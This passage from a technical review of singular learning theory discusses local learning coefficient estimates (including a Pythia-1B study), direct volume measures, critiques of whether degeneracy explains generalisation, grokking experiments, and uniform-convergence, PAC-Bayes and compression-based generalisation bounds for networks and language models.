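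To see whether the ranking carries over to language models, Hitchcock and Hoogland also estimated the LLC of an attention head in a small transformer. The RMSProp version of SGLD gave similar LLC curves over training at different step sizes, while plain SGLD did not. The true values are unknown, so this result shows that the estimates were stable, but not that they were accurate.

### What the estimate measures in Pythia-1B

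The Pythia-1B study tested how much of an LLC estimate goes beyond the Fisher matrix. Ji and colleagues defined K as the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions to those of the altered model, so that every checkpoint is an exact minimum and the Hessian there is the Fisher matrix F. They then moved the weights of one component by Gaussian amounts with standard deviation r. Each displacement came with its opposite, which cancels the odd-order terms and leaves

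average K ≈ Ar² + Br⁴

where A is half the trace of F. Measuring the average at r and at r/2 separates the parts, because subtracting four times the second from the first cancels A and leaves ¾Br⁴.

They accepted a displacement only if it preserved the model's predictions. Among other conditions, K could not exceed 0.02 nats and accuracy could not change by more than 2 percentage points. At r = 0.025, or 2.5% of a typical weight, every draw met the conditions for 99.96% of the component–checkpoint pairs in their main panel. At r = 0.2, the share fell to 52%.

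The quartic part was tiny, and in practice the LLC estimates contained almost no information beyond the Fisher matrix. The Fisher matrix alone predicted the average K with a median error of 0.04% at r = 0.025 and 0.65% at r = 0.1. Even at τr² = 10⁴, where the LLC estimate no longer depends only on the trace, the median quartic correction was 0.03% of the estimate. At the final checkpoint, the LLC estimates for the 144 components, taken at τr² = 10, had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the trace of F.

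This does not show that the model's true LLC is half the rank of F. A fourth-order direction adds little to the average loss at such small distances and would have its full effect only at a much larger τ. But reaching τr² = 10⁶ with r = 0.1 would require nβ = 10⁸, or about 2 billion examples, and MacKay's count was still rising at that point.

Ji and colleagues also tested whether the geometry reflects what each component does. They measured a component's importance by setting its output to zero and recording how much the predictions changed. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in the Fisher trace had a median rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in importance, after adjusting for loss, weight size and training step. Most of this correlation comes from a trend shared across the whole model. The correlation was still 0.50 when they replaced each component's importance with the median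 over all components, and 0.26 when they replaced it with the importance of another component chosen at random.

At the final checkpoint, ranking components by their LLC estimates gave a similar order to ranking them by importance, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. The study covers one model and mostly one artificial task, so these correlations may not generalise.

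Its warning about SGLD applies more widely. Ji and colleagues ran the standard software with a pull of γ = 100 and 160 steps on five components and the whole model, at four checkpoints. At each setting, none of the 48 chains ended in the region where predictions are preserved. With the smaller of two step sizes, 10⁻⁵, the chains moved a typical weight by about three times its size. Most of the estimates were negative because the gradient had fine-tuned the model on the sample and lowered its loss. Earlier runs, with far less weight on the loss, raised the full model's loss from 1.4 to 10.6 nats, close to the 10.8 nats expected from guessing uniformly among all 50,304 tokens.

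Making the pull strong enough to keep the weights within 5% of their typical size would take a γ of about 700,000, and the loss would then have almost no influence on the samples. Ji and colleagues therefore recommend checking each draw directly. At the smaller step size, the noise moves each weight by about 0.04, compared with 0.03 in Lau and colleagues' largest linear networks. Whether a move of this size is local depends on the size of the trained weights and the sensitivity of the model, so users need to check it for each network.

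### Measuring volume directly

Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose published a method in 2025 that estimates the volume itself. It starts at the trained weights and moves outwards in random directions until the predictions have changed by a chosen amount. If R(u) is the distance reached in direction u, the volume of the region is the average of R(u)^d times the volume of a unit ball. (With a Gaussian prior in place of plain volume, the answer stays finite even when some directions are completely flat.)

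The exponent d makes the average hard to estimate, because a few rare directions with large R dominate it. In a quadratic bowl, a typical random direction gives a volume based on the arithmetic mean of the curvatures, while the true volume depends on their geometric mean. The logarithm of the volume is then too low by

(d/2) log(arithmetic mean/geometric mean)

If half of a network's million weights have curvature 1 and the other half have curvature 0.0001, the estimate is too small by a factor of about 10^850,000. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by favouring flat directions, which they identify from gradient statistics that common optimisers already store. Their estimate is still generally a lower bound. They found that overfitted networks occupied smaller regions than networks that generalised well.

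The volume at one tolerance and the LLC measure different things. In a bowl with a million weights, multiplying every curvature by 100 lowers the log volume by 2.3 million nats but leaves the LLC at 500,000, because the curvatures affect only the constant in the volume law. At a fixed n, however, the free energy also depends on that constant.

LLC estimates also correspond to a particular loss tolerance, because the sampled networks have an average excess loss of λ̂ log n/n. With an estimate of 1,000 from 50,000 examples, the sampled networks are on average 0.22 nats per example worse than the trained one. That is a large change for a classifier with a training loss near zero, and the volume law may not hold at a tolerance this large.

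| Method | What it measures at finite n | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of eigenvalues above a cut-off | Directions steeper than the cut-off | No gap in the spectrum to fix the cut-off |
| MacKay's count | Directions that the data resolve, given a prior | Ignores fourth-order directions and depends on units |
| LLC estimate | Average rise in loss around w\*, scaled by nβ | Depends on the pull, the step size and the length of the chain |
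| Direct volume | Size of the region with similar predictions | Usually only a lower bound, and depends on the tolerance |

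## Does singular learning theory explain generalisation at realistic data sizes?

People use singular learning theory to support a strong claim and a weak one. The strong claim is that singularities, where the loss lacks a quadratic shape in some direction, control how well real networks generalise. The summary of *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes this claim when it says the theory "explains why neural networks generalize through degeneracy in loss landscapes". The weak claim is that networks tend to generalise better when many weight settings near the trained one have almost the same loss, and that LLC estimates from the available data usefully measure this. It does not require any exact singularity, and most critics of the theory accept some version of it.

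### How many examples before λ applies?

Watanabe's theorems fix the number of weights and let the number of examples, n, go to infinity, without specifying how large n must be. Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* that even a small network can need an astronomical number of examples. He considers a network that computes Σ a_h tanh(b_h x) with 128 hidden units, and therefore 256 weights, where the inputs are standard normal and the target is the zero function.

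The argument splits the network's output into Hermite polynomials, one for each degree k, which are uncorrelated when the inputs are normal. K is then half the sum of the squared coefficients. Vaintrob computed these coefficients for random incoming weights between −1 and 1, and found that their squares fall off roughly as e^(−π√k). The even ones are all zero because tanh is an odd function. (The π is twice the distance from zero to the nearest complex number at which tanh is infinite.)

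With n examples, a coefficient whose square is far below 1/n makes no detectable difference to the loss, so only coefficients of degree up to about (log n/π)² matter. For a million examples, these are the ten odd degrees from 1 to 19. The data then constrain the network in at most about ten ways, so the LLC estimate λ̂ can be at most about 5. For a trillion examples, the limit on λ̂ is about 20.

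Vaintrob compared these limits with a λ of 64. If all the outgoing weights are zero, the output is zero for any values of the 128 incoming weights, so λ is at most 128/2 = 64. Reaching that value would require 128 detectable coefficients, and so about 6 × 10²¹ examples.

However, λ is about 5.7, not 64. The loss is more degenerate where the incoming weights are also near zero, and the exact formula for tanh networks gives λ = 260/46. PhD candidate Benjamin Gerraty pointed out the error in a comment and Watanabe by email, and Vaintrob accepted the correction. By Watanabe's analysis, 64 is correct for a different model, in which the incoming weights are fixed at random values and only the 128 outgoing weights are trained.

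The correction makes a large difference in this example. A λ of 5.7 needs only 12 detectable coefficients, which take about 3.5 million examples by the same estimate. The estimate ignores constant factors that could change the example count a hundredfold. Vaintrob replied that the fundamental problem remains, and the estimate supports this for wider networks. With 10,000 hidden units, λ is 50, which requires 100 detectable coefficients and about 10¹⁹ examples. These numbers are minimums, because λ̂ may still be below λ when the limit first allows it to reach λ.

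Vaintrob also makes a stronger conjecture, that λ̂ is proportional to (log n)² until it levels off. The free energy would then grow as (log n)³ instead of log n. The conjecture assumes that the detectable coefficients vary independently, which Vaintrob does not know how to prove. A sampling experiment agreed with the conjecture, but Vaintrob warns that such sampling is unreliable at large n. λ̂ must also level off at 5.7 rather than 64.

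Gerraty also objected that the required number of examples grows with width only if λ does. In two-layer linear networks, and in some ReLU networks, λ stops growing once the hidden layer is wide enough, so this argument gives no reason to expect that they need an astronomical number of examples. Vaintrob agreed that λ is much lower for linear networks, so the argument does not cover every architecture.

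### Small eigenvalues can do the work of zeros

The model with fixed incoming weights shows that a network can behave as if it had few parameters without being singular. Its Fisher matrix is invertible as long as the hidden units compute linearly independent functions. Let ν_h be the eigenvalues of this matrix. For one output and standard normal priors, Watanabe's calculation gives a generalisation error of approximately

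½ Σ_h ν_h/(nν_h + 1)

This is MacKay's count of the parameters that the data determine, divided by 2n, so eigenvalues well below 1/n add almost nothing. With 128 smooth hidden units, the eigenvalues fall off rapidly for the same reason that the Hermite coefficients do. At a million examples, this regular model therefore has roughly the error of a model with 10 or 20 parameters. Its error reaches the classical value of 64/n only when n is so large that even the smallest eigenvalue is well above 1/n.

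This also weakens Watanabe's comparison between fixing the incoming weights of a wide tanh network and training them, because at realistic sample sizes the error of the regular, fixed-weight model may be far below the value its λ implies.

Watanabe proves one inequality that holds for every n. The free energy of the network with both layers trained is at most the average free energy of the networks with fixed incoming weights. Free energy is the sum of the losses on successive examples, so the total prediction error over the first n examples is also no larger on average when both layers are trained. The proof uses only the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. This argument applies to both singular and regular models, so the inequality is not evidence that singularities cause the improvement.

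Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, fitted polynomials of degree up to 1,000 to 500 examples and estimated their LLCs. The model is regular, so λ should be half the number of coefficients, but the estimates were lower, and were lowest when the inputs came from the narrowest interval, −0.5 to 0.5. A likely explanation is that x²⁰ is never above one millionth on that interval, so 500 examples contain almost no information about its coefficient. Lakkapragada instead suggests that restricting the inputs creates singularities because different coefficients could then give the same function, but two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval. The experiment supports the weak claim, because the estimator detected directions that the data could not resolve, but it counts against reading a low estimate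 as evidence of a singularity.

### Real targets are not exactly singular

Real problems are almost certainly not realisable. In an earlier post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob argues that this is a serious problem for the strong claim, because a typical small change to the loss removes a singularity. Only the degeneracy from the architecture's symmetries would remain, and Vaintrob considers this small compared with the effects researchers measure.

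The usual reply is that a small enough change cannot be detected from the data. For example, K = w⁴ has λ = ¼, and adding 0.0001w² makes the minimum quadratic and raises λ to ½. With 10,000 examples, the relevant tolerance is about 0.0001, and the set of w with K below it shrinks by only 0.25%, so the posterior is almost unchanged. The quadratic term becomes important only below K ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁸, which takes around 50 million examples to detect. Until then, the model behaves as if λ were ¼, and the exact value of ½ is a poor guide to its behaviour.

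This reply supports the weak claim but makes the strong one harder to defend, because if λ̂ depends on the tolerance, it is no longer a fixed property of a singularity. The reply also works best when there is a clear gap between effects we can detect with the data and those we cannot, and such a gap may not exist.

Vaintrob's example is approximating a trained weight matrix by a product of two narrower matrices, as in low-rank adaptation. Here, singular learning theory gives a lower λ when some of the target's singular values are exactly zero. In real weight matrices, however, the i-th largest singular value is roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α between 0.3 and 0.5. If α = 0.5 and the largest is 1, the 100th is 0.1 and the 101st is 0.0995. No cut-off separates the values that matter from those that could be treated as zero, and with more data, ever smaller values become distinguishable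 from zero. Vaintrob concludes that the theory's prediction fails here even as a first approximation, although the post omits most of the calculation.

In *Learning zero*, Vaintrob nevertheless accepts much of the weak claim, agreeing that the volume of the low-loss region controls generalisation in Bayesian learning and that λ̂ is a sound way to measure it at finite n. The dispute is about what produces the volume. Vaintrob expects singularities to matter mainly in small parts of a network, such as the few Fourier components a network uses for modular arithmetic.

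### Gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling

The theorems describe a posterior, but engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the gradient of the loss on small random batches. Stephan Mandt and colleagues showed in 2017 that SGD approximately samples from a posterior under restrictive assumptions. One of these assumptions, that the loss is quadratic near the minimum, fails when the minimum is degenerate.

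The error of λ/n applies to predictions averaged over the whole posterior, but an SGD run would end at a single weight setting even if it sampled the posterior perfectly. For a single random draw from the posterior, the theory gives an expected error of (λ + ν)/n, where ν is the singular fluctuation, so a low λ alone does not guarantee a low error.

Fisher information also determines how SGD moves. At a true parameter, the gradient on a batch of B independent examples is pure noise with covariance I(w)/B, so it has no component along a null direction of I(w). SGD can move in such a direction only after noise in other directions has pushed it off the set of true parameters.

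*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* tests the consequences in models with one or two weights, whose output is a polynomial in the weights times the input. The experiments compare where many SGD runs end up with where the posterior concentrates:

- *One sharp minimum and one degenerate minimum.* With a high enough learning rate, runs left the sharp minimum at a constant rate and settled in the degenerate one. The posterior also prefers the degenerate minimum. The learning rate and the sharpness of the first minimum affected the escape rate much more than the batch size did.
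- *Two degenerate minima.* Runs that started near the less degenerate minimum never left it, even with momentum, although the posterior concentrates on the more degenerate one.
- *A valley that curves quadratically across its width.* Noise pushed the runs back and forth across the valley, and the gradient off the valley floor carried them towards its most degenerate point. They slowed down near that point, so their distribution matched the posterior only roughly.
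- *A valley that is flatter than quadratic across its width.* Here the Fisher matrix is zero along the whole valley floor, and so is the noise. Runs stopped where they reached the valley, with no barrier in their way, while the posterior gradually concentrated on the most degenerate point.

Degeneracy thus attracts SGD in some cases and traps it in others, which is evidence against the strong claim for trained networks. However, we cannot tell from models with one or two weights how often trapping occurs in large ones.

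SGD can also be biased towards some solutions in ways that the learning coefficient λ does not explain. In the two-weight model with true slope 1, the gradients with respect to a and b are bG and aG, where G is the same random number in both. An SGD step with learning rate η therefore multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²G². With η = 0.01 and batches of ten, a² − b² halves about every 70,000 steps, so SGD drifts along the hyperbola ab = 1 towards (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The LLC is the same everywhere on the hyperbola, so it cannot explain this drift. The drift does not change the model's predictions.

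### Which functions does degeneracy favour?

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) writes that he does not believe the theory explains generalisation in neural networks at all. Degeneracy makes some functions easier to learn than others, but a network generalises well only if those functions resemble the one that generated the data. This objection would apply even if networks were perfect Bayesian learners with unlimited data.

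A one-weight model shows why a low learning coefficient λ does not by itself explain generalisation on real data. The model is y = (c + w³)x plus unit noise, where the designer chooses the constant c and w has a uniform prior between −1 and 1. If the true slope is c, then w = 0 and λ is 1/6. For any other slope within range, λ is ½. The model gives 10% of its prior probability to slopes within 0.001 of c, compared with 0.1% under a uniform prior on the slope. The low λ therefore makes the model learn a slope of c quickly, but the geometry is the same for any c, so it gives no reason to expect real data to have that slope.

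The theory explains how a model with far more parameters than its target needs can generalise, and why the BIC penalty is wrong for such a model. Explaining why neural networks generalise on images or text also requires the premise that these architectures have a low learning coefficient λ for the functions behind such data. The exact results for tanh and linear networks provide some support, since λ is low when the target needs few hidden units or has low rank. But someone still has to show that real targets are simple in this sense, and the explanation is circular if the only evidence is that networks learn them well.

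Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied to Skalse that the theory does not yet provide what people want from it, and suggested a table comparing what they want with what it provides. He added that Skalse's preferred alternative is also a study of learning in singular models, and that researchers could investigate how it relates to λ. This reply broadens the subject but does not supply the missing premise.

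In a separate exchange, Jesse Hoogland conceded that the argument against counting parameters applies to BIC but not to VC theory. Hoogland also agreed that existing results concern new data from the same distribution as the training data. These results therefore do not explain how a network behaves on unfamiliar kinds of input.

### Tests on grokking

Some networks fit their training data early but predict new data well only after much more training, a pattern called grokking. Grokking is a useful test of the theory because the early and late solutions have nearly the same training loss but generalise very differently. If the strong claim is right, the late solution should have the lower λ, and this difference should explain why the network switches to it.

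*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* compares formulas for the learning coefficient λ of the memorising and generalising solutions in a network that adds two numbers modulo a prime p. The network has 2p inputs, one hidden layer of H units with the activation z², and p outputs. For the memorising solution, the paper treats the incoming weights as fixed at their random initial values, which gives a λ between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pH. For the generalising solution, all the weights vary and λ is ½H(3p − 1), provided the solution has no special structure.

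In the main experiment, p is 53 and H is 1,024, so the formulas give between 2,783 and 27,136 for memorising and 80,896 for generalising. The theory needs the generalising value to be lower. However, the values are not comparable, because those for memorising leave out the incoming weights. The generalising value is also over 99% of d/2, because its formula removes only one rescaling direction for each hidden unit.

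According to the paper, λ could be lower if the trained network effectively uses fewer distinct units. The network would have to use at most 343 of its 1,024 units for λ to fall below even the upper memorising value. The estimated λ of the final networks rose in proportion to their width, so the number of distinct units would also have to grow with width. The closed-form comparison therefore does not show that grokking moves a network to a solution with a lower λ.

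There is also too little data for the theorems to apply directly. There are only 53² = 2,809 possible pairs of numbers. Dividing 80,896 by 2,809 gives an error of about 29 nats per example, whereas a network that always outputs zero has an error of only 0.5 under unit noise.

The training curves are better evidence. Over 100 random seeds, the LLC estimate rose to a peak and then fell as validation accuracy improved, while training accuracy hardly changed. The estimates used only training data, so they contained information about generalisation that training accuracy did not. This supports the weak claim but does not show that a singularity caused the change. The trace of the Hessian also rose and fell during the transition, and only after accuracy had levelled off did it begin to rise again while the LLC continued to fall. The paper leaves the link between the posterior and SGD as an open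 problem.

Vaintrob describes another theory of grokking on modular addition, a mean-field account that does not rely on singularities. It treats each hidden unit's weights as approximately an independent draw from a common distribution. The main part of the free energy is then a fixed amount per hidden unit, given by an integral over that distribution. This amount need not be rational, whereas λ must be, and no single region around a singularity determines it. Vaintrob reports that experiments confirm the theory's predictions. If so, the free energy is still useful in this task, as the weak claim requires, but singularities do not control it.

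Lakkapragada tested whether free energy also predicts how long grokking takes, on the hypothesis that the delay depends exponentially on an energy barrier, as the rate of a chemical reaction does. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks to add modulo 53, using 40% of the pairs for training, and 168 grokked. The logarithm of the delay had a negative slope against the change in free energy, but the fit explained little of the variation. Lakkapragada counts the slope as agreement with the hypothesis, although the formula as printed gives a positive one. The test also used the difference in free energy between the two solutions, which does not determine the height of the barrier between them. The results therefore provide little support for the claim that free energy predicts the delay or the claim that the delay depends exponentially on a barrier.

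A similar test on 60 small networks that compress many features into few dimensions was inconclusive, because the sign of the slope depended on how Lakkapragada detected transitions.

Lakkapragada also mentions an unpublished comparison on a sine-wave regression task. A wide ReLU network memorised the data and a linear model on Fourier features generalised, but the network had the lower LLC estimate. If this result holds up, a lower LLC does not indicate better generalisation when the models have different architectures.

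## What do generalisation bounds that make no use of Fisher information show?

A second branch of classical learning theory bounds the gap between training and population loss by measuring how many different functions a model can compute. Its proofs take no derivatives with respect to the weights, so they remain valid when the Fisher matrix is degenerate. But for large networks the bounds are uninformative because they are higher than any possible error.

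### Bounds that hold for every function at once

Suppose that the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1, as it does when it counts mistakes, and let L(w) and L_n(w) be its averages over the population and the training set. For a single w chosen before seeing the data, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that L(w) exceeds L_n(w) by more than t to e^(−2nt²). Training chooses w after seeing the data, so a guarantee must cover every function that training might have chosen. If there are M of them, the probability that at least one has a gap above t is at most M·e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

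L(w) ≤ L_n(w) + √((log M + log 1/δ)/(2n))

A network with a million 32-bit weights has M = 2^(32,000,000) possible settings, so log M is about 22 million. With 50,000 examples, the bound on the gap is about 15, which is vacuous because no error can exceed 1.

When a model has infinitely many functions, one of three other quantities does the work of M:

- *VC dimension* is the largest number of points that the model can label in every possible way. If it is k, the model can label n points in at most (en/k)^k ways, so k·log(en/k) replaces log M, up to constant factors.
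- *Rademacher complexity* measures how well the model fits noise. Give each training example a random sign, +1 or −1, find the function whose outputs agree best with the signs, and average the agreement over many draws. For a classifier with outputs ±1, the result is 1 if the model can fit any signs, and the gap is at most this number plus a term of order 1/√n.
- *The covering number* at scale τ is the smallest number of functions that leaves every function of the model within τ of one of them. As Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, point out, its logarithm typically grows like d·log(1/τ) in a regular model with d parameters.

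VC dimension and Rademacher complexity depend only on the set of functions, not on how the weights represent them. They are therefore the same for the two-weight model y = abx as for y = cx, and redundant weights do not loosen the bounds based on them. This does not make the bounds useful for real networks, however. Dziugaite and Roy note in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) that the VC dimension of a neural network is typically at least its number of weights, so a VC bound can fall below 1 only when there are at least as many examples as weights.

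### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of standard image data sets with random ones and trained ordinary networks on them, without changing the learning-rate schedule or any other setting. The networks still fitted the training set perfectly. On CIFAR-10, the test error rose to 90%, the error rate of random guessing among its ten classes, as the share of random labels approached 100%.

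The same networks generalise well on the real labels, so the same architecture, training method and sample size can produce either a generalisation gap of 0.9 or a small one. A bound that depends only on these three things must cover both cases, so it must be at least about 0.9 even for the real labels.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why we can't assume that training uses only a small, simple part of what the network can represent. If the functions within reach of training were simple, the gap between training error and true error would be small even for random labels. The true error is unavoidably high for random labels, so the training error would have to be high too, but it was nearly zero. Explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, doesn't explain why networks generalise either, because Zhang and colleagues found that they could generalise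 without it.

Later bounds used properties of the trained weights, such as their size. Peter Bartlett had shown in the 1990s that the size of the weights can matter more than their number. But Dziugaite and Roy found that the best Rademacher bounds for ReLU networks were vacuous when evaluated on solutions found by SGD. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) also reports that some bounds can fail to reflect that generalisation improves with the size of the training set.

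Nagarajan and Kolter argued in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) that bounds may fail because they cover many functions at once, however small the set. In a simplified example, each input has one informative coordinate, equal to s times the class y = ±1, and a million noise coordinates, each normal with variance one millionth. A linear classifier computes w = Σ y_i x_i from 1,000 training examples, as one gradient step from zero would, and predicts the sign of w·x. A prediction is right when the score y(w·x) is positive, and s is set so that the informative coordinate adds 0.5 to every score.

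- On a new example, the noise adds a random amount of about ±0.03. The score stays close to 0.5, so the classifier makes practically no mistakes.
- On a training example, the example's own noise is part of w and adds 1, which gives a score of about 1.5.
- On a training example with the signs of its noise coordinates reversed, the noise subtracts 1. The score is about −0.5, and the prediction is wrong.

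The reversed data set is exactly as probable as the original. So for almost any data set, training on other data could easily have produced a classifier that has almost no error on the population but misclassifies every example in this data set. A bound that limits the gap between sample and population error in both directions, for all the classifiers training is likely to produce, must allow for this case and is therefore close to 1. The example does not rule out bounds that only limit how far population error exceeds sample error, because here the sample error is higher. The classifier is linear and its Fisher matrix is invertible, so degeneracy does not cause the failure.

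Many theorists have since changed their goal. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes newer work in which researchers favour accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous worst-case bounds.

### A covering number with exponent 2λ

Muta and Imaizumi connect covering numbers to degeneracy by looking only at functions near one solution. Their first theorem holds at any local minimum w\* of an analytic population loss:

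rank of the Hessian at w\* ≤ 2λ(w\*)

where λ(w\*) is the local learning coefficient. The proof changes coordinates so that the excess loss becomes |u|² plus a function of the remaining coordinates, where u has as many entries as the Hessian has positive eigenvalues. The other function is never negative. Adding it can only shrink the low-loss region, so λ is at least the value for |u|² alone, which is half the rank.

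They suggest using 2λ to decide how many of a network's small eigenvalues to treat as zero. This works for the exact λ but not for the usual LLC estimate. In a quadratic bowl, twice that estimate equals MacKay's count of the directions that the data determine, which never exceeds the rank. The estimate therefore errs low, which makes it unreliable as an upper bound on the rank. In experiments on small networks with the smooth activation GELU, twice the estimate was at least roughly the number of large eigenvalues. With ReLUs, which break the assumption of an analytic loss, the results did not clearly show this.

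The second theorem needs more. The problem must be realisable, with w_0 a true parameter, and the variance of the loss gradient at w_0 must be no larger than a constant times the Hessian in every direction, as it is for negative log-likelihood. For a small enough ball of radius δ around w_0, the covering number of the loss functions in the ball is then at most

(1 + 2G/(τ − Cδ²))^(2λ(w_0))

for every scale τ above Cδ², where G and C are constants. A classical bound would have d in the exponent.

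The restriction on τ comes from how the proof treats flat directions. In a direction where the Hessian is zero, the condition on the variance makes the loss gradient the same for almost every example. The average gradient is zero, so each of these gradients is zero too. Moving a distance δ in such a direction changes the loss function by at most a multiple of δ², so at scales above Cδ² the proof only needs to cover the curved directions. This gives the rank of the Hessian as the exponent, which Muta and Imaizumi then replace with 2λ, which is at least as large. The version with the rank is the stronger result, so the part of λ that comes from directions of fourth or higher order doesn't improve the bound.

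Some such restriction is necessary. Two 3-by-3 linear layers with a target of zero have 2λ = 7, but weights near the origin can produce any small 3-by-3 matrix, and these matrices form a nine-dimensional family. If the answers contain noise, different matrices give different loss functions, so the covering number grows with exponent 9 at fine enough scales.

From the covering number, Muta and Imaizumi derive a bound that holds for every w in the ball, including one that training found, with probability at least 1 − e^(−nη²/(2B²)):

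L(w) ≤ L_n(w) + 96√(2λ(w_0)GB/n) + Cδ² + η

where B is the highest possible loss in the ball. If G and B are both 1, the second term is below 1 only when λ is less than n/18,432, or 2.7 for 50,000 examples. The bound is therefore vacuous for practical networks.

The bound also takes different values at weights that compute the same function. One of the paper's examples is a network of two linear layers with three inputs, two hidden units and ten outputs, and its target has rank 1. λ is 7 at one solution and 10.5 at another, although both represent the target exactly and have the same population loss. The bound is lower around the first solution because fewer distinct functions lie near it, but this difference matters only if training stops at a random point in the neighbourhood.

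### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") cover an average over weights instead of every function. The user fixes a prior φ before seeing the data and may then choose any distribution ρ over the weights, using the data freely. The loss again lies between 0 and 1. The derivation has three steps:

1. For a fixed w and any t > 0, the average of e^(t(L(w) − L_n(w))) over training sets is at most e^(t²/(8n)). This is the lemma behind Hoeffding's inequality.
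2. The same limit holds after averaging over w drawn from φ, because φ does not depend on the data. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average over φ for the actual training set is at most e^(t²/(8n))/δ.
3. For any function h(w), the average of h over ρ is at most KL(ρ‖φ) plus the logarithm of the average of e^h over φ, where KL(ρ‖φ) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Apply this with h = t(L − L_n) and divide by t.

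The result is

E_ρ[L] ≤ E_ρ[L_n] + (KL(ρ‖φ) + log 1/δ)/t + t/(8n)

and the best t turns the last two terms into √((KL(ρ‖φ) + log 1/δ)/(2n)). Strictly, one has to choose t in advance. David McAllester's version of 1999 avoids this at the cost of a small extra term in log n. If φ gives equal probability to M functions and ρ picks one of them, the divergence is log M, and the bound is the one for finite models.

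Degenerate solutions make the divergence smaller. Let ρ be the prior restricted to the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. If this region has a share v(ε) of the prior, the divergence is log(1/v(ε)), and by the volume law this is

λ log(1/ε) − (m − 1) log log(1/ε) + constant

For a regular model with a million weights, λ is 500,000. At ε = 0.01, the first term is then 2.3 million nats, and with 50,000 examples the bound on the gap is 4.8. If λ were 1,000, the first term would be about 4,600 nats and the bound 0.21. Both calculations leave out the constant, which contains the curvatures and can be large. The argument also doesn't require a singularity, because at a given ε a regular model with many very small curvatures can have an equally large low-loss region. This supports the weak claim for singular learning theory rather than the strong one.

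Wang and Yang turn this into a bound for Gibbs posteriors, which are posteriors with any loss in place of the negative log-likelihood. They assume that the loss varies little between examples wherever the excess loss is small. The square root then disappears, and the average excess loss is at most a constant times

(λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + log(2/δ) + C₀)/n

at every n, where C₀ does not depend on n. Watanabe's theorems, by contrast, describe only the limit of large n.

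The constants are large, however. For squared error with predictions between −1 and 1 and noise of variance 1, the factor in front is at least 144. Squared error cannot exceed 4 in this setting, so even without C₀ the bound is informative only if λ log n is below n/36. With 50,000 examples, λ must be below about 128. Wang and Yang also apply the result to recovering a d₁-by-d₂ matrix from some of its entries, as a product of two factors with inner width H. Their estimate of C₀ grows like H²(d₁ + d₂) times a logarithm, whereas λ is at most ½H(d₁ + d₂). The bound is explicit at every n, but at realistic n the term containing λ may be smaller than the term containing C₀.

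### From compressed networks to guarantees

Any method of compressing networks defines a prior over them. Suppose the method encodes each network as a string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. Then a network with a string of ℓ bits can be given prior probability 2^(−ℓ), because these probabilities sum to at most 1. The divergence for a single network is then ℓ log 2, so the gap is at most √((ℓ log 2 + log 1/δ)/(2n)). With 50,000 examples, this bound guarantees a gap below 0.1 only if the network fits into about 1,400 bits.

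Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with many more weights than examples. They used a distribution ρ instead of a code. Starting from weights found by SGD, they added normal noise to each weight and adjusted the means and variances to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound. According to *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), their bounds on the error for MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, were between 0.16 and 0.22. The bounds apply to a network that draws new weights for each prediction, not to the network that SGD found.

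In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi and colleagues extended such bounds to language models. Words within a document are not independent, so they treated whole documents or long sequences as the examples. This left far fewer examples than weights, so the model had to be extremely compressed. They trained GPT-2 small so that all its weight changes depended on a small number of trainable values. For sequences, the bound on the share of wrongly predicted next tokens was 96.17%, compared with 99.99% for guessing, and the bound on the loss was 12.09 bits per token, compared with 15.62. These bounds certify that the compressed model predicts new text better than guessing, but it writes mostly disconnected words.

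Lotfi and colleagues then changed what the bound promises. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), every token counts as a data point. The guarantee covers the contexts in the training data and averages over the next tokens that might have followed them. It does not cover new contexts. In exchange, much milder compression is enough, and a quantised GPT-2 small with a non-vacuous bound writes coherent text. (Quantising means rounding each weight to one of a few values.)

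Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, sharpen the token-level bound. Let C be the length of the model's code in nats divided by the number of training tokens, and V the number of different tokens. The loss on resampled next tokens exceeds the training loss by at most

C log V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap

where Σ measures how much the loss varies between tokens, and the quantisation gap is the rise in training loss from rounding the weights. The term √(2C) pays for mixing a little uniform guessing into the predictions, without which a single token could have an unlimited loss.

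Developers who want the lowest loss for a given amount of computation train on about 20 tokens per weight. With 3 bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, C is then about 0.1 and the four terms add up to about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is about 2 nats, and guessing uniformly at random gives a loss of about 11 nats. The bound is far from vacuous, but far above the actual gap, which is tiny when a model sees each token once.

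Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia models with 4-bit weights, leaving out the largest model because it did not quantise properly. The bound fell as models grew. C, the largest term, stays the same when bits per weight and tokens per weight are fixed, so the improvement came from the training loss, Σ and the quantisation gap.

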